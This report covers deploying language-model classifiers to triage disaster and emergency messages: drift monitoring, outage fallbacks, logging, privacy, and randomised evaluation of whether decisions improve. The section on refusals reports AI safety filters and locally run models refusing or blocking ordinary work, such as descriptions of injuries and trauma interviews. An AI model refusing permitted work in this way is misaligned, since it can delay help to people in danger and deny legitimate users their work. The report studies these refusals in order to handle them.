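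Software can monitor for some of these signs. *LLM-as-classifier* (2025) recommends tracking the mix of labels, the appearance of topics that fit no category, and how far a category's messages have moved from its typical content. The last measure can rise while the number of messages in the category stays the same, for instance when "shelter" messages change from requests for a bed to reports of illness in the hall. *Temporal Narrative Monitoring in Dynamic Information Environments* (2026) describes a system that groups similar messages without fixed categories and follows the groups over time. Its developers tried it on messages about a crisis in Venezuela. In a flood, such a system might reveal a new group of messages about dialysis even if the classifier had scattered them over four categories.

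An agency shouldn't rely on automated alarms alone. In *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026), researchers gradually changed the data going into a classifier, and its precision fell from 0.78 to below 0.70. None of the monitors that worked without human labels gave a reliable warning. One compared 22 inputs at every step and raised alarms by chance even before the data changed. The classifier didn't process text, so other monitors might do better on messages, but the result is a good reason to keep reading samples of messages even when every graph looks normal.

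Once staff have confirmed a new need or place name, they can edit the prompt or retrain a classifier, then test the change on labelled messages before using it.

### Outages, refusals and other failures

| Failure | First response | If it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Lost power | Run the screens, router and local computer on batteries or a generator | A partner agency outside the area takes over the messages |
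| Lost network | A small local model sorts whatever still arrives | Staff sort phone and radio reports by hand, on paper if necessary |
| Provider outage | Switch to the local model after two minutes | Try a second provider |
| Rate limit | Merge copies, then send the overflow to the local model | Ask the provider for a higher limit |
| Changed model | Return to the earlier version if the provider still offers it | Use the local model until the new version passes the tests |
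| Refusal | A person reads the message at once | Try a different model on similar messages |
| Malformed output | Retry once, then send the message to a person | Return to the last prompt and model version that worked |

#### Power, networks and providers

Jensen and colleagues found that 78% of the products they counted need a continuous connection and only 10% work fully offline. In *Responsible GenAI Use During Active Armed Conflict*, Ali, Lee and colleagues (2026) surveyed 89 volunteers from Sudan's Emergency Response Rooms, a mutual aid network, and only 44.9% reported sufficiently stable internet access. One volunteer said that power cuts and network failures postponed work and created backlogs. Colleagues with better connections sometimes did the tasks that others couldn't. This is a simple fallback for any agency with a partner in another region.

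A provider's service can also fail while the agency's own connection works. On 4 March 2026, an internal scheduling system at OpenAI ran a large batch of queued operations at once, which reduced capacity and disrupted several models for about 30 minutes (OpenAI, 2026). At the example's average rate, about 2,100 messages would arrive in that time, ten of them urgent. If the agency's software kept retrying until the service recovered, most of the ten would miss the ten-minute deadline for a boat.

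A contract with a second provider reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it. On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had outages on the same morning. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports that a routing error kept some users out of ChatGPT for about 34 minutes, while some Grok services were down for about three and a half hours. Anthropic blamed an infrastructure problem for Claude's outage. SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, confirmed an outage at its computing centre in Memphis and apologised to partners that use it. Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, pointed out that it is unusual for all three to fail at once, and the outages may not have shared a cause. But a buyer can't easily tell whether two services depend on the same data centre, so at least one fallback should run on the agency's own equipment.

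The local model should sort messages, not discard them. A model like Gemma 2 would forward about 1,200 an hour, more than three times what two reviewers can read. A simpler fallback is a conventional classifier that runs on any office computer. In *Lightweight Machine Learning for Classifying Disaster-Related Social Media Posts* (2026), one such classifier trained on about 70,000 messages had an accuracy of 0.83, but its F1 averaged over categories was 0.66. It could put relevant messages into broad or non-humanitarian categories, so staff should also read the messages in those categories when they can.

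#### Rate limits and changed models

Providers cap the number of requests a customer can send per minute. The example averages 69 messages a minute, but if a quarter of a day's messages came in one hour, as happened with the calls in Kerrville, the rate would be over 400. The agency needs to agree with its provider in advance on a limit above that rate. Merging duplicate messages before they reach the model reduces the number of requests without losing information, as long as the software keeps the originals.

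A provider may also replace a model during the event, and the agency may see no error message. The hourly test messages can reveal the change, because the same model with the same prompt should give nearly the same answers. Jensen and colleagues point out that an add-on is also exposed to any change in its parent product.

#### Refusals

Safety filters meant to stop models from producing harmful material can also block descriptions of real injuries. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) reported that OpenAI's filtering service flagged text that merely referred to violent events, including news. *Visual Affect Analysis* (2026) found that Gemini 2.5 Flash blocked photographs of accident victims, corpses and a bloodied child, while GPT-4.1 blocked only sexual images. Newer models may behave differently, so an agency should check with its own graphic test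 messages.

Running a model locally avoids the provider's filter, but the model can still refuse requests because of its training. *GeopoliticalQA* (2026) switched to a locally run open model after commercial filters refused some material on conflicts and humanitarian crises. In *Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?* (2026), Zhu, Stringfield and colleagues ran two small Llama models locally on interviews with 21 Black men who had survived gun violence. The models refused 44% of requests on average, most often because of graphic violence. Slurs in the transcripts almost guaranteed a refusal, even when the speaker wasn't insulting anyone. The task was finding themes in long interviews, so the refusal rate for short messages could be much lower.

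A refused message probably describes an injury or a death, so it should go to the front of the reviewers' queue, but the software must first recognise the refusal. *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (2026) reports that Microsoft's Azure service blocked a request before the model had answered, returning an HTTP 400 error and an explanation that the prompt had triggered its content policy. Software that doesn't read the explanation may mistake the error for a temporary fault and retry the same message indefinitely, and software that ignores errors will lose the message. Sending the message to a different model can help, because models differ widely in what they refuse.

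Malformed replies need similar handling. The software should save their raw text, since a sudden rise in malformed replies may be the first sign that the provider has changed the model.

### When to switch off

Without the model, reading every message would take 23 people at every hour of the day. Two reviewers reading in order of arrival would reach 8,640 of the day's 100,000 messages, including about 43 of the 500 urgent ones. A model whose recall had fallen to 50% would still show them about 250 urgent messages. The duty officer therefore has to compare the faulty system with what the people on duty could do without it, and a partial switch-off is often the best choice.

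- If the random samples contain two urgent messages within 24 hours, the system stops discarding. It sorts the whole queue instead, and the duty officer calls in more readers. A system that misses 25 messages a day would trigger this rule by mistake on about 1% of days, and one that misses 475 would trigger it on 80%.
- If one language, channel or district fails, people read all its messages, and the model continues with the others.
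- If more than ten of the 100 test messages move between forwarded and discarded, the local model takes over.
- If the log stops recording, the model may sort messages but not discard them, because nobody could find the discards later.
- If incoming volume falls to what the reviewers can read, perhaps by the third day, they read everything.

While the model is off, manual sorting works best when volunteers have very few choices to make. As in Haiti, each volunteer can see one message at a time in a language they know, and decide only whether someone may be in danger now. Before switching the model back on, the duty officer repeats the opening checks. The model then sorts the messages that nobody read while it was off.

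### Logs and personal data

The software should write each message to the log before sending it to the model, so that a crash can't lose it. Besides the record for each message described earlier, a later review needs

- every change of threshold, prompt, model or fallback, with the time, the reason and the name of the person who made it,
- every error, with the raw reply,
- every sampled discard, with the reader's label and its chance of selection, without which nobody can recalculate the estimate of misses, and
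- the periods when each channel was down, so that reviewers don't mistake an outage for a quiet night.

Three days of messages take up about 600 megabytes at two kilobytes each, so the agency can easily keep an encrypted copy outside the disaster area.

The same log holds the names, addresses and injuries of people in danger. Agencies often hire temporary staff after disasters, which adds to the risk of a leak. In March 2025, a temporary employee of the NSW Reconstruction Authority, an Australian state agency, uploaded a spreadsheet to ChatGPT, which the agency hadn't authorised. The spreadsheet had more than 12,000 rows about applicants to a flood recovery housing programme, with names, contact details, home addresses and dates of birth. The agency confirmed only in October that the upload affected 2,031 people, according to Times News Group's *NSW authority's AI breach exposes 2000+ locals*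 (2025). It has since added safeguards against such uploads.

A written rule against uploading sensitive information is probably not enough. Ali and colleagues interviewed Sudanese volunteers, one of whom had the model draft project texts and then added names and budgets by hand. Another refused to upload lists of the people her group had helped. Three others described similar limits but also seemed to upload names, numbers or original records, though it isn't clear whether they had removed identifying details first.

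Limits on sharing personal data are safer when software enforces them. Before a message leaves the agency's computers, a program can replace names and phone numbers with codes and keep the key locally. The model can judge urgency without a name, and software on site can find the address. Some risk remains, because models can sometimes infer where a person lives from other details. The agency should also block unapproved AI tools on its devices and provide an approved one, since staff under pressure will otherwise look for their own. Volunteers should see only the message they are reading, and only the staff who call people back should see phone numbers.

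After the disaster response ends, the agency can keep the full log under restricted access until a fixed deletion date. For training and future tests, it should use a copy with invented names and addresses. Someone who knows the area should check that copy, because a description like "the baker's widow by the bridge" may identify a person as surely as her name would.

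## Finding out whether decisions improved

A complete log shows what the system did during the disaster, but not what would have happened without it. To learn whether the system helped, an agency needs to decide what "helped" means and then make a fair comparison. Supporters make four different claims for these systems, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the others.

| Claim | What would support it | Published evidence for language models in emergencies |
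|---|---|---|
| The model classifies well | A comparison with labels from people who didn't see its answers | Many tests, mostly on old tweets |
| Staff work faster | The same work, timed with and without the model | Mostly staff's own estimates, for paperwork |
| Decisions improve | A comparison of what people decide with and without the model | None from a disaster |
| People are better off | Waiting times, injuries and deaths with and without the model | None |

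A model may find a plea for help that nobody acts on. It may save staff an hour, but they may have no crew to send if crews are as scarce as they were in Türkiye.

### Where the published evidence stops

*Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations* (Lee, Kim and Chang, 2026) reviewed 18 studies published between January 2021 and August 2026. In 11 of them, researchers built a model from past records and tested it on more data of the same kind. None of the 11 tested the model on independent data or checked its calibration. In one of these studies, the model was more accurate than call-centre specialists (60.8% against 47.6%) but rated more cases too low (8.1% against 6.7%), which is more dangerous than rating them too high.

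Only two of the 18 studies used a language model as the main model, and neither involved real calls. In one, GPT-4o Mini picked which ambulance request should come first and agreed with paramedics 76.5% of the time, or 93.8% when the paramedics were unanimous. In the other, *DispatchMAS* (2025), language models simulated calls between a dispatcher and a caller. Four physicians assessed 100 of the conversations and rated them highly. The system contacted the right other service in 94% of cases and gave advice in 91%. Because the dispatcher was simulated, the study doesn't show what real dispatchers would do with the software's help.

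The review excluded preprints and conference papers, where much of the work on language models appears, but that work doesn't fill the gap either. *Sim911* (Chen, Chason and colleagues, 2024) describes a language model that plays callers so that dispatchers in Nashville can practise. In a user study, 90% of participants found it at least as effective as training led by a person. A test of the training itself would compare how trainees taught each way later handled calls. Decostanzi and colleagues asked experts to rate generated situation reports, but not to make decisions from them. Domfeh and Dancy describe a system that writes disaster response plans within seconds for people to check. That time doesn't include the checking, which could take longer than the writing. Domfeh and Dancy call for rigorous tests in real conditions.

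No published study seems to have randomly given some emergency managers, dispatchers or humanitarian analysts a language model and compared their decisions with those of colleagues without one. No study seems to have measured how such a model affected people in a disaster, either.

RAND's August 2026 report also treats the matter as unsettled. Jensen and colleagues list questions for researchers to answer within one to three years. One is whether, and under what conditions, language models can effectively support emergency management tasks, judged by the criteria disaster researchers already use for an effective response. Another is what outcomes have followed where organisations already use AI products. They didn't observe how any of the 1,179 products they counted perform, and they recommend that funders pay for research on language models to guide pilot projects.

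### Two randomised trials in ambulance dispatch

The nearest randomised evidence comes from two trials in ambulance services, both of which used older machine learning software. The first is the Copenhagen trial of cardiac arrest alerts described earlier. In the control group, the software recorded alerts but didn't show them to dispatchers. When no alert appeared, a dispatcher couldn't tell whether the classifier had found nothing, had a hidden alert or was down. The people who later checked the recordings didn't know which group each call belonged to.

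The alerts made no significant difference to the share of cardiac arrests that dispatchers recognised (93.1% with alerts, 90.5% without) or to how often dispatchers gave instructions for chest compressions (64.8% with alerts, 61.9% without).

Blomberg and colleagues showed that a model can classify well in live use and still hardly change what people do. Over the whole live period, their classifier found 85.0% of cardiac arrests, close to the 84.1% it had found on stored calls, while dispatchers found 77.5%. When dispatchers saw its alert, it came on average about 20 seconds before they recognised the arrest.

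Alert fatigue may not be the main reason. The trial assigned 2,581 alerts to dispatchers' screens in 16 months, about five a day for the whole centre, so each dispatcher rarely saw one. Blomberg and colleagues wrote that they should have given dispatchers more training on the alerts.

The second trial had a more encouraging result. In *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026) studied moments when one ambulance came free while at least two low-priority patients were waiting. The trial ran at two Swedish dispatch centres from February 2021 to December 2024. The dispatcher selected the waiting patients and pressed a button. In a random half of cases, the screen then marked the patient with the highest predicted risk. The model predicted risk from the patient's details, the nurse's answers to structured questions and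 the words in the nurse's notes.

The crews later measured each patient's vital signs, and the researchers combined these into a standard score of how ill the patient was. The researchers counted a decision as correct if the first ambulance went to the patient with the worst score, or if the scores were tied.

| | Without the marker | With the marker |
|---|---|---|
| Situations analysed | 585 | 660 |
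| Ambulance went to the patient with the highest predicted risk | 54.0% | 80.9% |
| Ambulance went to the illest patient | 62.5% | 68.3% |
| Median time from pressing the button to sending the ambulance | 202 seconds | 96 seconds |

The marker clearly changed decisions and probably improved them a little. At the measured rate, 17 decisions with the marker would produce about one more correct choice than 17 without it. But the result was only just significant (p = 0.047). The researchers estimated some missing vital signs with a method that involves chance, and they warn that rerunning it could put the result on either side of the significance threshold. They also hadn't planned the comparison of dispatch times in advance. Lee and colleagues rate this trial at high risk of bias and the Copenhagen trial as raising some concerns.

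Dispatchers followed the marker almost as often when the model's confidence was low (80.3%) as when it was high (81.7%), although the model's choices were right 67.4% of the time at low confidence and 78.5% at high confidence. The coloured confidence signal apparently made little difference to them.

#### Whether the results carry over

Much of the difference between the two trials' results may come from how much room the dispatchers had to improve. Copenhagen's dispatchers already recognised nine in ten of the arrests in their trial. In Sweden, choosing at random which waiting patient got the ambulance would have been correct 55.7% of the time, and dispatchers without the marker chose correctly only 62.5% of the time. The Swedish dispatchers also asked for the comparison, while the Danish alert interrupted a conversation and was usually wrong.

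Like the Swedish case, a disaster queue has more needs than crews, and it has even more room for improvement if most messages would otherwise go unread. But the Swedish nurses questioned every caller before the model received any information. The researchers also trained the model on records from the same service and left out patients with high-priority emergencies. A seven-word post from someone stranded on a roof gives a model far less information, and a new disaster won't resemble the training data as closely.

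Neither trial tested software that discards messages, so neither shows what happens to people whose requests for help go unread. Neither trial measured whether patients recovered better. A language model that writes out its reasons could influence a dispatcher more or less than a coloured marker does.

### Replay and shadow mode

The cheapest test is to replay the messages from a past disaster. For each recorded rescue, staff compare the time someone first acted on the message with the time the system would have shown it to a reviewer. If a plea arrived at 01:10, a volunteer opened it at 02:25, and the system would have ranked it first at 01:11, the system could have saved up to 74 minutes. The actual saving depends on whether a reviewer was free at 01:11, believed the message and had a crew to send. Replay also leaves out people the original response never found, unless staff search the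 unread messages for them.

Shadow mode means running the system on live messages without letting its output affect the response. The model cannot have read about a live disaster in its training data, and live messages include the outages and odd messages that stored data often lacks. The hidden alerts in Copenhagen worked this way and covered all 32 cardiac arrests that the control group's dispatchers missed, suggesting a possible gain of 9.5 percentage points. When dispatchers saw the alerts, the gain was 2.6 points. Any benefit estimated from replay or shadow mode is therefore best read as an upper limit.

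In Copenhagen a dispatcher was at least talking to every caller, but in a message queue, shadow mode could leave a family on a roof by hiding a plea that the system has found and nobody has opened. An agency can appoint one person outside the response team to check any message that the system ranks as urgent and that staff haven't opened after, say, 15 minutes. If the plea is real, that person passes it on and records the time. Because this shortens the wait for help, the comparison understates the possible gain for those messages, but that is a minor drawback.

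### Exercises with random assignment

Exercises are the quickest way to find out whether people decide better with the system. Suppose 20 teams of two each work through stored messages from two floods. Each flood lasts three hours and has 3,000 messages, nearly three times as many as two people can read in that time, and 30 of them are urgent. Each team handles one flood with the system and the other without it, and the organisers draw lots to decide which flood gets the system and which comes first. Comparing each team with itself keeps a few excellent teams from distorting the result, and drawing lots for the order balances the effect of practice.

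The teams have to see the system's real output, including its mistakes, because hand-corrected labels would hide cases where people follow a wrong answer. The messages should include some false addresses. Afterwards, experienced responders judge each decision from the log without knowing whether the team had the system.

An exercise can't show whether rescue boats would have arrived sooner, and people who know they are in one are probably more alert than they would be on a third night shift. But an exercise takes only a few weeks to organise, and suitable events already exist. The *EMOTR Y2 Field Tests Report* (2025) from PNNL, a US government laboratory, covers field tests with emergency managers in Nashua, Boulder County and Seattle. Organisers of such events could add random assignment at little extra cost.

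### Random assignment in live use

A live trial would give a misleading answer if the system ranked a random half of the messages and left the rest in order of arrival, because the messages compete for the same reviewers. Moving one plea from 40th place to 5th pushes 35 other messages down by one place each. The ranked pleas would look much better off even if the average plea waited as long as before.

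The Copenhagen study avoided this problem because each call had its own dispatcher. The Swedish study avoided it by assigning all patients waiting for the same ambulance as a group. For a message queue, the agency has to assign whole shifts or centres.

An agency that randomizes by shift can pair shifts at the same time of day, such as Monday night and Tuesday night, and toss a coin to decide which one uses the system. Unread messages pass from one shift to the next, so each message should count towards the shift in which it arrived.

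Staggered introduction, which statisticians call a stepped-wedge design, suits a group of centres that will all get the system eventually. With 12 centres, for example, none has the system in the first month, and then two more, chosen by lot, start using it each month until all 12 have it. Each month, researchers compare the centres that have the system with those still waiting. A wet October affects both groups, so it doesn't look like an effect of the system.

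The drawback is that a centre may have no flood or other emergency in those seven months, and would then add no data about emergencies. The participating centres can instead define a busy period in advance, for example any hour with more messages than the staff can read, and use every such hour, including those caused by storms and big public events. Collecting enough cases will still be slow. The Swedish dispatchers took almost four years to assign 1,845 situations, and the researchers could use 1,245 of them.

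A vendor may well withdraw a hosted language model in less time than that. The Swedish researchers twice retrained their model on newer data without changing its design, and a committee monitored its performance throughout. An agency could likewise define what it is evaluating as "a model that has passed our tests", with rules for replacing the model, instead of one particular version.

Staff can also undermine random assignment. The Swedish software gave the same patients the same result if a dispatcher pressed the button again, but adding another patient could produce a new one. The researchers excluded 350 situations because staff had started a new comparison before sending an ambulance. Of these, 200 had first been assigned to the group without the marker, compared with 175 in an even split. Dispatchers may have tried again in the hope of seeing the score, so software for a shift-based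 trial should fix the assignment before the shift begins.

An agency needs an ethics committee to decide how to handle consent before a disaster, because people awaiting rescue can't be asked to sign consent forms and no committee will meet on the first night. The Swedish ethics board let the researchers include patients without asking first, write to them afterwards and remove anyone who objected. This excluded 250 of the remaining 1,495 situations. In Denmark, the dispatchers gave written consent and the ethics committee waived the need for its approval.

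### Choosing what to measure

The outcomes have to come from what responders did, and staff have to define them before they see any results.

| Outcome | How to measure it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time from an urgent message's arrival to the first correct action | Time stamps in the case log, with a judge who doesn't know whether the system was on | It looks better if slow cases drop out |
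| Urgent messages acted on within 30 minutes | The same log, with unanswered messages counted as late | It treats a delay of 31 minutes like one of ten hours |
| Teams sent to false addresses | Crew reports, per 100 trips | It falls if the agency becomes reluctant to send anyone |
| Urgent messages that nobody acted on | Crew and hospital records, plus a random sample of discards | Nobody may ever learn about some of them |
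| Staff hours | The roster | Saved hours may have come from reading less carefully |

An action is "correct" if an experienced responder would have chosen it with the information available at the time. Sending a boat or phoning back for a missing address could count, but opening the message shouldn't.

Suppose ten urgent messages arrive. Without the system, staff act on all ten after an average of 40 minutes. With it, they act on eight after an average of 20 minutes and never see the other two. The average has halved, but it leaves out the two unanswered messages. Counting unanswered messages as late, and reporting them separately, prevents evaluators from overlooking them.

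Judgements about which messages were urgent must not depend on the model. Spangler and colleagues chose vital signs as their main measure partly because they had not trained their model to predict them. For disaster messages, the best evidence is what the crew found on arrival. If no crew visited, the best evidence is a label from two people who haven't seen the model's score.

The Copenhagen trial's main result covered only real cardiac arrests. The researchers removed the false alerts, which made up most of the randomised calls, and separately estimated the number of extra ambulances. A triage trial should count wasted trips among its main outcomes, because the boats sent on them are also needed for real cases.

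### How many messages a trial needs

Suppose staff now act on 70% of urgent messages within 30 minutes, and the agency wants to detect a rise to 80%. The usual formula for the number of messages in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Using 1.96 limits the chance of reporting a nonexistent difference to 5%, and using 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real rise of this size. With p₁ = 0.7 and p₂ = 0.8, the calculation is 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.16) / 0.01, or about 290 urgent messages with the system and 290 without it.

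This assumes that messages are independent, but messages in the same shift share the same staff, weather and supply of boats, so they tend to succeed or fail together. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures this. It is 0 if messages in one shift are no more alike than any others and 1 if they all have the same result. With m urgent messages per shift, the trial needs 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many urgent messages as it would if they were independent. The numbers for a correlation of 0.05 are as follows.

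| Urgent messages per shift | Multiplier | Messages per group | Shifts per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 290 | 290 |
| 20 | 1.95 | 566 | 29 |
| 160 | 8.95 | 2,600 | 17 |

The last row is close to the earlier example of 500 urgent messages a day in three shifts. Each group needs 17 shifts, and the total of 34 is more than eleven days of continuous disaster. Busier shifts hardly help, because each group would still need about 15 shifts even with an unlimited number of messages per shift. If the correlation is 0.1, each group needs 31 shifts instead of 17. An agency can estimate the correlation from the logs of past events. Several agencies will usually have to pool their results.

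The formula also shows why trials rarely measure survival. If 2% of people who send urgent messages die and the system could cut this to 1.5%, a trial would need about 10,800 independent messages in each group to detect the difference.

The sample-size formula also casts some doubt on the Swedish trial. Spangler and colleagues expected a rise from 65.3% to 70.3%, which by the formula required nearly 1,370 situations in each group. They planned for about 1,500 in total, which gave them only slightly more than a 50% chance of detecting that rise, and they stopped before reaching that number because one of them had a doctoral thesis to finish. Small trials that reach significance tend to exaggerate the effect, so a larger trial might find a rise of less than 5.8 points.

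### Whether to wait for trials

The case for using these systems before such trials exist starts with staff shortages. *Investigating the Role of AI in Emergency Management* (Foubert, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes pervasive staffing problems and shrinking funds. Markle Foundation's *AI for Disasters + Emergencies* (2026) argues that AI can help agencies combine information better and free staff for critical work that only people can do. Greenberg and Anderson found that situational awareness was emergency managers' greatest challenge. Some staff already use language models through personal accounts, so refusing to adopt a system doesn't keep the models out of disaster response.

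Supporters can also point out that on the day of 100,000 messages, even a poor model would show two reviewers about 250 of the 500 urgent ones, compared with about 43 if they read in order of arrival. It seems unreasonable to demand a randomised trial before accepting that 250 is better than 43, particularly if the trial takes four years and people drown in the meantime.

Putting the 250 messages on a screen may not improve decisions. In Copenhagen, the classifier caught more cardiac arrests than the dispatchers did, but its alerts hardly changed how many the dispatchers recognised. Some harms are also hard to see without a comparison, because people who don't know a system exists can't complain that it misses most pleas in their language. Most of the American emergency managers in the workshops behind *To What Extent Should Emergency Managers Trust Artificial Intelligence?* remained cautious,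 partly because they couldn't see how the systems reach their answers. Foubert and colleagues add that commercial products are extremely costly, and an office with one employee may get more from hiring a second than from software of unknown value.

The supporters' argument is convincing when nobody would otherwise read the messages. In that case, a system that only changes the reading order can hardly do worse than order of arrival, provided it has passed its tests on new disasters and staff still sample the bottom of the queue. The argument is much weaker for a helpline whose staff already read everything, and for any system that discards messages staff would have had time to read.

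States can test whether these systems improve decisions without delaying their adoption. Jensen and colleagues cite a 2025 survey in which only 11% of state and local emergency management offices had their own AI resource, and another in which 79% of state agencies wanted AI that they didn't yet use. Most offices will therefore get these systems over several years, in an order that depends on budgets and on who asks first. A state that can equip five counties this year and five the next can draw lots for the order. This doesn't lengthen the average wait beyond what the budget already requires, and the counties still waiting provide a comparison until every county has the system.
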